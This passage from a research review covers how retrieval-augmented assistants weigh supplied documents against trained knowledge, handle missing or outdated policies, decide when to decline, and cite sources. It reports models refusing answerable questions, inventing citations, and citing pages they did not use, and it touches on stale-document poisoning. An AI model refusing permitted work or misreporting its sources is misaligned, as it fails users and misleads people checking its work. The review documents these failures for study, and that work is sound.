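| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

The last two columns appear to leave out replies that matched neither answer. The first column includes many cases where the model started with a wrong guess or no firm answer, since the models could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own. But the pattern also holds for the best-known third of the subjects, where every model except Llama followed the sentence at least 94% of the time.

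The second column matters for assistants that answer before they search. If an assistant tells a customer that returns usually take 30 days and then finds the 14-day clause, its earlier statement is part of the text it continues. Telling GPT-5.5 "You said" followed by its answer had almost no effect, and it still followed the document 98.2% of the time. That rate dropped to 84.0% only when the answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own turn. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in a quarter of its replies in this condition.

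Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found much less regularity in 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In their basic prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. Averaged over all the models, the answer was the remembered capital rather than the one in the prompt 30% of the time. The figure was 58% for official languages and 7% for company founders. The founder figure was low partly because the smaller models had never learned who the founders were.

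Larger models relied more on memory, with wide differences between families. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant raised the share of remembered answers by 21 percentage points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3, but lowered it by 13 in Alibaba's Qwen3. The phrasing of the question mattered more than size, family or further training, so testing a model with a single prompt reveals little about it. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in the plain question format, but gave it 95.0% of the time when it had to complete a prompt ending "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Fouilhé and colleagues fed the models raw text without the usual chat format and allowed ten tokens for an answer, so these rates can't be used to predict how a customer-service assistant would behave.

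### Why the earlier studies disagreed

By 2024, some studies seemed to show that models ignore documents, and others that models believe any document they are given. Jeripity Venkata argues that the studies had measured three different situations. In the first, a document appears alone, and its quality determines whether the model follows it. In the second, the context also includes support for the model's own answer, either because the model has already stated it or because another passage supports it, and the model's familiarity with the fact matters most. In the third, the instructions determine which source should take precedence.

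The best evidence that a passage's quality matters comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested the same models on both kinds of altered passage. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often kept their prior beliefs when the passage was made by swapping words, but followed the fluent passages. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same tendency in all 31 of their models, which followed the document more often, by a median of 19 points, when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the bare false sentence.

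This explanation is incomplete. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the documents, and those one-line assertions won about as often as Xie's longer passages. T5 had also trained on many of Longpre and colleagues' questions, and its memorization ratio was highest on those, so some of the early resistance to the documents came from that training. If a change of phrasing can move one model from 0% to 95%, sorting studies into three situations won't predict the rate in a fourth.

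### What changes the outcome

Models follow implausible documents less often, even when told to ignore what they already believe. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) collected answers that each model gave consistently across differently worded prompts, then tested the model with passages that agreed with those answers, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. For a model that answered that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an absurd one is that a dance party did. When told to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones, the largest gap among six models.

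That result looks inconsistent with the 100% column in the table. The most likely reason is that Jeripity Venkata's questions only required copying a name from the sentence, while Sun and colleagues' passage-only task often required paraphrase or inference, and the model had to write an explanation before choosing an answer. In a separate task, where models only had to extract a sentence from the passage, conflict made little difference. If this reading is right, an assistant may accurately quote a clause that conflicts with what the model believes and still misapply it.

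Models are more likely to keep their own answer over the document's when the subject is familiar, mostly if they have already stated that answer. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered, a contrary sentence changed its answer for 95.3% of the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.7% of the most-viewed. The rate fell by a similar or larger amount for GPT-5.5 and Llama but hardly changed for Gemini. In ClashEval, models also followed the document less often when they had assigned a higher probability to the answer they gave without it. However, a country's prominence had a clear effect in only 17 of the 31 open models, and it had none in Qwen3-32B.

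Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, isolated the effect of wording by expressing each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways. Across 16 open models, commands ("Remember that..."), formal language, appeals to an authority and baby talk were more persuasive than average. Hedged claims, questions and reports of what someone's brother believes were less so. The claims represented things a user might say, so the ranking may differ for retrieved pages, but it gives some reason to write "Customers have 14 days" instead of "Returns may normally be possible within 14 days".

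Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage also improved answers in the passage-only task, about as much as adding an explanation of why the passage differed from the model's answer, and sometimes more. In Fouilhé's experiments, one extra copy of the false sentence raised agreement with it to between 85% and 97% in every size of Pythia, the oldest model family tested apart from GPT-2. Repetition would likewise make an assistant more likely to follow a wrong page that appears twice in the library.

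The type of task can outweigh all of these influences. Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% with agreeing passages to 33.7% with plausible contradictions, then recovered to 71.8% with absurd ones. The model often relied on plausible text despite being told to ignore it, though it had resisted absurd text when it should have accepted it.

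### Protection against bad documents has a cost

Much of this research aims to stop models from repeating false documents, which is the opposite of what a firm with a sound policy library needs. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,250 questions with altered documents, and it answered 63.0% correctly. Three Claude models scored between 76.0% and 79.4%, perhaps because the alterations, which Gemini had written, misled other models less. Telling Gemini to override the document when it conflicted with established facts raised its score to 73.5%. A prompt that made it write out the document's answer and its own, then identify the claim on which they differed, raised the score to 78.1%.

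With a returns policy, the same instruction could lead the assistant to "correct" a 14-day limit to 30. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for documents' general tendency to raise confidence, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. Once the paper's halved figures are doubled, this cut GPT-4o's adoption of wrong documents from about 61% to 21% but raised its rejection of right ones from about 4% to 17%. The method suits a search engine that faces satirical web pages, but for a shop whose pages are nearly all correct, it would add far more errors than it removed.

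Enterprises therefore have to guard against planted or outdated text by controlling which pages enter the library, rather than by asking the model to judge whether a rule sounds right.

### Inside the model

The models in these experiments are stacks of layers, each made up mainly of attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so a head can bring "14" from the policy passage to the point where the model is writing its answer. The feed-forward network works on each position separately and is usually thought to add facts learned in training. Both add their output to the same running total, from which the model computes the probability of each next token. The model can answer "30" instead of "14" because the heads bring too little from the passage or because the feed-forward networks add too much from training.

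Jeripity Venkata cites evidence for both faults from a 2025 paper on a detection method called ReDeEP. The paper traces unfaithful answers to copying heads that fail to retain the passage's information and to feed-forward layers that overwrite it, and confirms both causes by intervening in the model. In a 2024 paper, Jin and colleagues sorted attention heads into "memory heads", which mainly recall what the model learned in training, and "context heads", which mainly bring in information from the document.

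Fouilhé and colleagues looked at when the contest is decided. Their method, the logit lens, takes the running total after layer $\ell$ and converts it into token probabilities as though that layer were the last. They then compare the document's answer $a_c$ with the remembered one $a_m$:

$$\Delta_\ell=\log P_\ell(a_c)-\log P_\ell(a_m)$$

A positive value means the model favors the document's answer over its own. In every model family tested, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the layers.

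These findings suggest weakening the memory heads, but doing so is unreliable. Fouilhé and colleagues report that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of several adjustments don't simply add up. An adjustment that helps a model follow a 14-day rule could therefore make it less likely to follow a 10-day rule. The division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers may also be less clean than the usual account implies. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes an experiment that removed most of the neurons in the feed-forward layers under study without much change in the model's predictions. The suggested explanation is that attention also stores knowledge. A firm that rents a commercial model over the internet can't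 adjust the heads at all, because it has no access to them.

### An unusual refund rule

Suppose the coat shop starts letting customers return a winter coat within 400 days, so that they can wear it for a second season. A customer asks on day 200 whether they can still return their coat. The search finds the right page, which is current and clear.

The model's prior is probably near 30 days, and 400 looks like a misprint for 40. If the customer asks how long the return period is, the experiments suggest that a recent commercial model will nearly always copy the number. The customer's actual question is riskier because the model must compare 200 with 400 and reach a conclusion that few shops would accept. The likely error is a wrong refusal, and the risk grows if the assistant mentioned a 30-day period earlier in the chat.

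The shop can reduce the risk by stating the rule flatly on the page, adding that 400 days is intentional and longer than for other items, and giving the reason. It should also tell the assistant to answer only from the policy. ClashEval found that GPT-4 followed documents more often when given a strict instruction of this kind than when invited to use its judgment.

Testing also needs unusual rules because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a final answer doesn't show which source produced it. If the shop's rule were 30 days, a correct reply of "30 days" wouldn't show whether the model had used the page. A firm can find the informative cases by asking every test question twice, with and without the policy. Where the answers differ, the policy departs from what the model already believes, and those clauses deserve the most attention. Pham Van and Tran show that such a disagreement doesn't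 establish which source is right, but here the shop already knows which one is.

An automatic grader can share the assistant's prior beliefs. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grading with that of human annotators on 50 answers. Agreement among the humans had a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, while agreement between GPT-4o and the humans was lower, at 0.79. In one case, the reference answer was that people can treat a toothache at home. The reply gave that answer but also repeated the passage's absurd advice, including motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. An automatic grader might similarly mark "You have 400 days" as an error, so someone should check its grades on unusual rules by hand.

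### From public facts to private rules

None of these experiments used a company's private rules. A model's training data may name Poland's capital thousands of times, and the model has one answer. The data probably never included a particular shop's return policy, so the model gives some probability to several return periods, with 30 days more likely than 14 and 400 very unlikely.

That should make the first error rarer. The closest comparison is ClashEval's set of news questions, which covered events too recent for the models to have learned. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of them correctly without the article and 97.1% with it. But most of these questions asked for figures such as the points a basketball player scored in one game, where many values are equally believable. A return period is more like a drug dose, because typical values make some figures look wrong. GPT-4o answered only 86.3% of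 the drug-dose questions correctly when given the correct page, its lowest score in the six subjects. Expectations about normal doses may have contributed, but the pages may also have been harder to read, and a model had generated the questions.

Policies also change, and the evidence on changeable facts is mixed. Augenstein reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time than about facts that never do, the reverse of what a user would want. Jeripity Venkata used the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a rough measure of changeability and found that it had no effect. However, those questions were about settled matters, such as a film's director, where edits seldom reflect a real change.

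Experiments with artificial conflicts probably exaggerate how often models resist documents. In a comparison that Augenstein describes, text retrieved by search rarely contradicted the model, and models resisted it less than they resisted invented passages. Prior bias is therefore likely to be a small part of the total error on everyday questions about ordinary rules. But an average would hide the unusual rules on which the bias is large, and those rules, though perhaps few, may be the ones customers ask about most.

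A direct test would need few resources. Researchers could write policies for fictional shops with return periods of 14, 30, 60 and 400 days. They would sample each model many times without a policy to measure how likely it is to give each period, and then supply the policy. Half the questions would be about the period itself and half about whether a particular customer still qualifies. The results would show how prior bias grows as a rule becomes less expected, and whether models are really less reliable at applying a rule than at quoting it. *HANDBOOK.md* is the closest existing test. It uses altered company handbooks, but it scores whole workplace tasks, which a model can fail for many other reasons.

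## Experiments with missing, outdated and contradictory documents

A model that follows its documents perfectly will still give wrong answers if the document that applies is missing, if an old version remains alongside the new one, or if two current documents disagree. To study these faults, researchers remove the passage that answers a question, replace it with an outdated one, or supply conflicting passages.

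### Relevant but insufficient passages

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a coat, and the search finds only a page on how to pack and post returns, which is relevant but doesn't contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define passages as sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A model can judge sufficiency from the question and the passages without knowing the right answer, so the check can run while a customer waits. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately hard examples.

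A passage can pass the sufficiency test and still mislead. The shop's old 30-day page and the store-credit clause without its exception for faulty items both pass because each gives a definite answer.

Humans judged the passages insufficient for 52 of the 115 questions. On those questions, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer 15% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40%. The models declined to answer 50% to 62% of the time, and their remaining answers were correct. When the passages were sufficient, the models answered wrongly only 3% to 14% of the time.

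Irrelevant or partial passages may be worse than none. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Google's small Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions whose passages were insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the passages may not explain the whole rise. Joren and colleagues tried to train a small Mistral model to decline to answer by fine-tuning it on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know". On one set of questions, it then declined less often than before (2.2% against 11.8%) and gave more wrong answers (74.8% against 59.4%).

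### Telling the model to stay within its documents

A plain instruction works better than that training did, at least when the gap is obvious. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. In one case, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score it requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When Mohammadi told them to answer only from the material and to say what it didn't cover, the rates dropped to 0% and 6%.

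The errors that remained were mostly overstatements. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". A policy assistant could similarly turn "most sale items" into "sale items" and wrongly refuse a customer a refund. Mohammadi's first automatic judge found such errors in 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's, but a stronger judge found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. The test had only 30 cases, all written by Mohammadi.

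*MisleadQA* (2026) tested a similar instruction on six models with 959 questions. The models declined to answer in 78% of the cases where the instruction called for it, up from 12%. But their accuracy on questions where they had a passage supporting the right answer fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

Results also vary by model. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) instructed 39 open and mostly small models to use only the context or reply "I don't know", and most still answered too often. In most model families, the larger versions relied more on what they had learned in training. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes reasoning models that detect that a question is underspecified but continue working on it and give a definite answer.

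### Why better search did not bring better answers

Improving the search might seem a more direct remedy for missing evidence. Mathur and colleagues tried it on their 947 AI policy documents, which researchers had divided into 7,893 passages. They started with ColBERTv2, a search model that gives every word fragment its own vector. It matches each fragment of the question, $u_t$, with the most similar fragment of the passage, $v_s$, and adds up the similarities:

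$$S(q,p)=\sum_t \max_s \text{sim}(u_t,v_s)$$

The researchers marked search results for 127 generated questions as relevant or irrelevant, and trained ColBERTv2 to score the relevant ones higher. They also trained Mistral 7B, the model that writes the answers, on side-by-side comparisons of answers to 2,000 generated policy questions. For this they used direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the answers that people preferred.

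They then tested each combination on 300 questions drawn from expert commentary on AI policy. An automatic grader scored accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Search | Writing model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original Mistral | 0.581 |
| Original | Original Mistral | 0.605 |
| Trained | Original Mistral | 0.580 |
| Original | Trained Mistral | 0.601 |
| Trained | Trained Mistral | 0.559 |
| None | GPT-5.4 | 0.777 |

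The trained search placed relevant passages nearer the top. Its mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, rose from 0.642 to 0.748 in the best version. However, the writing model received the top 20 passages, and the share of all relevant passages that reached the top 20 fell from 59% to about 50%. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because the researchers had labelled only passages that the original search found.

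Mathur and colleagues put more weight on gaps in the collection. When asked about the US defence authorization act for 2026, which the collection lacked, the search returned the acts from earlier years. The original Mistral sometimes presented their provisions as the 2026 ones, but the trained version did not. For a question about South Korea's public sector, the search returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the model described their contents as South Korean policy. When the right document is missing, a better search finds a more convincing substitute. The paper supports this explanation with examples but doesn't count how often it happens, and differences of two to five points on 300 questions could partly be chance.

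GPT-5.4 did best without any documents, probably because it had learned about these public laws in training. It would have no such advantage on a shop's private rules.

Some systems search again when the retrieved passages are missing information. In Rashtchian and Juan (2026), *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, Google describes a product in which one component compares the question with the passages and a draft answer, identifies what is missing and requests another search. The product correctly answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions while choosing among four document collections. That figure doesn't measure how often it declines to answer when no document has the answer.

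*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested the effect of missing evidence by removing the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three collections. A model using a hybrid search declined to answer 76.7% of the time and invented an answer 12.8% of the time. With searches that required particular words to appear, those figures were 82.8% and 8.3%. The suggested reason is that an empty result is a clearer sign of missing evidence than a list of loosely related passages.

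### When the search finds an old rule

An outdated page gives no sign that anything is missing. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine. Their poisoning rate is the share of a model's correct unaided answers that become wrong when the model is given a document stating the old rule. It resembles the context bias measured in ClashEval.

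Without an instruction to trust the document, the rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. Telling the models to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. When the document was current, the four open models in the main comparison followed it 97% to 100% of the time.

This shows that telling an assistant to use only its documents stops it from filling gaps but also makes it more likely to follow an outdated page. The poisoning rate probably understates the risk for a firm because it counts only cases where the model had already learned the new rule, and models have seldom learned a firm's own rules.

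Stating when a rule stopped applying helps models more than dates alone. For 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date of the question, so that the rule was valid on one date and superseded on the other. The models' answers changed only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, the large Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The large Llama model did so in 47 when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved less. A label such as "Applies to purchases before 1 March 2026" is therefore much better than "Published February 2024".

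*HoH* (2025) found that outdated text lowered accuracy and misled models even when current text was also available. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a question about Node.js 15.14.0 retrieved documentation pages for three versions that disagreed about whether a function was stable. VersionRAG's method records how versions are related and uses those relations in its search. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that this method answered 90% of its test questions correctly, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

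### Recognizing a contradiction

Documents can also disagree when none is out of date. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had experts classify Google results for 458 questions and specified how a model should respond to each class:

| Relationship between the results | Questions | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer plainly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers |
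| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Report the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the newest |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source |

The best of five models identified the type of conflict correctly 65.3% of the time. With an ordinary prompt, between 59% and 68% of responses took the expected form. Asking the model to classify the conflict first raised that share by 9 percentage points on average, and giving it the correct type raised it by 24. The gains were smaller where the model had to pick one source over another. For outdated information and misinformation together, the share for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode rose from 74.2% to 75.8% when it classified the conflict itself, and to 80.3% when it was given the type. A common error with outdated sources was to hedge, for example by offering the old and new figures as alternatives.

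Later work suggests that finding a contradiction is easier than handling one. In a check on 100 examples, the automatic method in *ConflictScore* (2026) found 60 of 67 conflicts and raised one false alarm. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) required models to decline flawed questions and give the correct reason, such as a contradiction or missing information. The best model did both in 73.0% of cases with a single document, but no model exceeded 47.4% with several.

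Cattan's classes suit web search better than company policy. If two departments publish different return periods for the same customers, the nearest class is "conflicting opinions", but a neutral account of both views wouldn't tell a customer which period the shop will honour. That depends on which document has authority, and the scheme has no class for conflicts of this kind.

### One question, three governing documents

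Suppose the coat shop has three documents. A 2024 refund page allows returns within 30 days, the 2026 policy allows 14, and a 2025 supplement allows 45 at the shop's island stores, where the post is slow. Three customers each write, "I bought a coat 18 days ago. Can I still return it?"

The first bought the coat at a mainland store on 10 April 2026 and is four days too late. The second bought one on the same day at an island store and has 27 days left. The third bought one on the mainland on 20 February 2026, before the new policy took effect, and has 12 days left under the old page.

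Similarity search can't distinguish these cases because its score depends only on the text of the question and the passage. All three customers typed the same words, so they get the same ranking, although a different document governs each case. Publishing the 2026 policy also left the old page's score unchanged, because the old page's text hadn't changed. If the assistant always preferred the newest document, it would wrongly refuse the second and third customers. Preferring the most recently edited file would be worse, because correcting a typo on the 2024 page would put it first.

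A few fields attached to each document would settle the matter:

| | 2024 refund page | 2026 policy | Island supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Customer policy team | Customer policy team | Island regional office |
| Purchases covered | 1 February 2024 to 28 February 2026 | From 1 March 2026 | From 1 June 2025 |
| Scope | All stores | All stores | Island stores |
| Precedence | Yields to supplements | Yields to supplements | Overrides the general return period |

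Ordinary software can look up the order, discard documents that don't cover its date and store, and apply the precedence rule to the rest. The model then receives 14 days for the first customer, 45 for the second and 30 for the third. If two documents still conflict, the owner field lists who can decide between them. It also lists who must update the record when a rule changes.

The third customer shows why the shop shouldn't simply delete superseded pages. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) notes that each version remains correct for its own period, and calls finding the version that applies on a given date "version resolution".

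### Gaps in the record

These fields help only if someone keeps them accurate. Ahmed and colleagues tested a search ranking that considered documents' dates and signs that they had been replaced. When the dates were reliable, it cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but many answers were still wrong.

An incomplete record of which documents have been replaced can make checking worse. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) used 48 internet standards that later standards had replaced. They asked models to check answers citing the old standards, and showed them the title, date and abstract of both the old and new standards. With a correct record of replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the entries, so the record listed 24 replaced standards as still in force.

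| Model | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Changing the entry from "in force" to "no replacement recorded" did not help. Adding a warning that the record was incomplete led every model except Gemma to catch most of the outdated standards it had started missing. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a later document had amended but not replaced.

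A firm could avoid this by keeping the two checks separate. Software would look up the record, a model would compare the documents without seeing the record, and a person would examine any disagreement. The firm could also prevent the gaps by making its publishing system reject a new policy until the owner has listed the documents the policy replaces or amends.

### The cost of declining

An assistant can avoid nearly all of these errors by declining whenever it is unsure, but customers would soon stop using it. In RefusalBench, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it could have answered. If a shop received 1,000 questions and its documents answered 950 of them, an assistant with those rates would decline at least 570 questions unnecessarily, while correctly declining about 48 of the 50 unanswerable ones. It should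 decline fewer answerable questions in practice, because those in RefusalBench contained deliberate minor flaws. Even so, in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of questions for which it had enough information.

How cautious an assistant should be depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one cost $c$, and passing the customer to staff cost $h$. If the assistant has probability $p$ of being right, it should answer when

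$$p-c(1-p)>-h,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c-h}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer costs four times what a right one is worth and passing the customer to staff costs nothing, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If passing the customer to staff costs half what a right answer is worth, the threshold falls to 70%. The threshold should be higher for questions about expensive refunds than for questions about opening hours, because a wrong answer costs more.

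To apply such a threshold, a firm needs a usable estimate of $p$, and the confidence that models report is a poor estimate. In RefusalBench, models reported maximum confidence in more than 73% of their responses, while their accuracy ranged from 40% to 69%. Joren and colleagues combined a model's confidence with the sufficiency check into a score, and had the system decline to answer when the score was too low. This raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions it answered.

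Often the assistant needs only one or two more facts. If it can't find a customer's order for a coat, it can ask where and when the customer bought it, then apply the right return period.

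## Audits of whether citations support the answer

An assistant usually links to a page so that the customer can check its answer. Auditors ask whether the cited passage exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it to reach the claim. A citation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a real page that contradicted its answer. An assistant could also give the 14-day return period from memory and then link to the right page. This would satisfy any customer who checked, even though the assistant hadn't used the page to answer.

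### Citation precision and recall

Most audits of support report two numbers, which *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines in essentially these terms:

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{sentences that their citations support}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that help support their sentence}}{\text{all citations}}$$

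Suppose the coat shop's assistant writes four sentences, all of them true, and attaches three citations:

| Sentence | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have 14 days to return an item. | Return periods | Yes |
| Sale items qualify only for store credit. | Sale items | Yes |
| Neither limit applies to a faulty item, which qualifies for a refund. | Sale prices | No, it doesn't mention faults |
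| Staff must confirm the fault first. | None | No citation |

Recall is 50% because two of the four sentences have support, and precision is 67% because two of the three citations are good. Deleting the bad citation would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%, so an assistant can score high on precision by citing rarely. Replacing the bad citation with a link to the page on faulty items would raise precision to 100% and recall to 75%.

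The best-known early audit is Liu, Zhang and Liang's 2023 study of search engines that write their own answers. The citations fully supported roughly half of the sentences, according to *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026). *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) presents ALCE, a benchmark that automates the scoring with an entailment model, a small model that tests whether one text implies another. The paper reports that the automatic scores agreed with human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. When ALCE flagged a citation as irrelevant, it was right only 66.1% of the time, because the entailment model can't recognize partial support.

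*ALiiCE* (2024) shows that if one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports half of it, ALCE counts the second as redundant, even though it is a reasonable citation. An assistant that cites both the refund page and the page on how staff confirm faults could lose points for the extra citation.

### Assistants that search the web

SourceCheckup, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, automatically checked whether cited sources supported the medical statements in language models' answers. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models lacked full support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements. The figures for responses are higher partly because one unsupported statement fails the whole response. If each statement had a 70% chance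 of support, independently of the others, a four-statement answer would be fully supported $0.7^4$, or 24%, of the time.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, followed in May 2026. The researchers put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models from five providers, then downloaded the pages the models cited. GPT-4o-mini scored the 761,495 pairs of a sentence and its source that could be evaluated, using a five-level scale that separates full support from faults such as a dropped qualifier or a reversed meaning. It placed 30.6% of pairs in the bottom two levels. Most sentences either had full support or had no basis in the cited page.

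Seo and colleagues also scored whether the type of source suited the subject, and 27.1% of citations failed, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. No model did well on both measures. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in only 12.3% of citations but chose unsuitable ones in 30.1%, whereas GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% and chose unsuitable ones in 8.0%. A company that supplies its own documents has already chosen the sources, so misrepresentation is the more relevant measure for a policy assistant.

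The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds because they could download only 58.3% of the cited pages, and the sites that blocked them were mostly forums. That reasoning holds for the rate of unsuitable sources but is weaker for the rate of misrepresentation, since a model can report a forum post accurately. The downloaded text may also have differed from the text the model received, which would make some accurate sentences look invented.

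*OpenBioRQ* (2026) had three open-weight models answer unsolved biomedical research questions, then checked separately whether their citations existed and whether they supported the claims. Nearly all of the citations existed, except those from GLM-5.1, whose invented citations were mostly clinical trial numbers. Of the 4,649 real citations, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The support rate is therefore 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counts. That choice also matters for policy documents. If an assistant says that faulty items qualify for a refund within 60 days, a page that confirms the refund but not the time limit gives only partial support.

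Invented citations often come from the model's memory. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) explains that a system with a search tool may still cite a web address it never visited.

### Assistants with a closed collection

In a closed collection, software can detect invented links by comparing each link with the pages the search returned. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long pilot at Bloomberg in which 55 employees put about 4,000 questions to an internal assistant that searched wikis, policy manuals and other company documents. The assistant sometimes produced plausible links to pages it hadn't retrieved. It also cited real documents that didn't contain the corresponding text, a fault the researchers call "citation drift".

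Kabra and colleagues then ran about 500 of the pilot's questions through two open Llama models. With an ordinary prompt asking for citations, 31% of answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and 18% from the 70-billion-parameter model contained at least one link to a page outside the search results. Requiring a citation after every sentence raised those shares to 54% and 23%. A firm that demands more citations may therefore get more invented ones. However, a pipeline that first copied passages word for word and checked them against the documents produced no invented citations.

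With the ordinary prompt, only 52% and 73% of answers cited at least one page that experts had marked as sufficient. These figures are harder to interpret because an answer could cite a marked page and misstate it, or cite an unmarked page that was just as good.

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) measured support more directly on a small, fixed collection of research papers. Human annotators found that the cited passages supported 78% of the RAG system's cited claims and failed to support 16%. One answer cited a passage for a position that the passage explicitly disclaimed. A substantial share of citations were therefore bad even with a controlled collection, though neither study tested the strongest commercial models on customers' questions about policy.

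### Citing after the fact

A model may know an answer from training, write it, and only then look through the passages for something to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. (An answer can be faithful in the usual sense and still have unfaithful citations in theirs.)

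Answering from memory becomes dangerous for a firm when a rule changes. An assistant that gives a shop's 14-day limit from memory will pass every audit of citation support until the shop extends the limit to 21 days. It may then keep answering "14 days" while citing the new page.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited its sources. The researchers took a short phrase that carried a citation, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the question again. A phrase without context doesn't support an answer, so they treated a citation to the altered passage as a sign that the model was matching words.

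Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The experiment behind the 57% measured how often models cited a passage containing a planted phrase. Other papers have misreported the figure as the share of RAG citations that models attach to answers from memory, but a model could also take its answer from one passage and then cite another that contains the same words.

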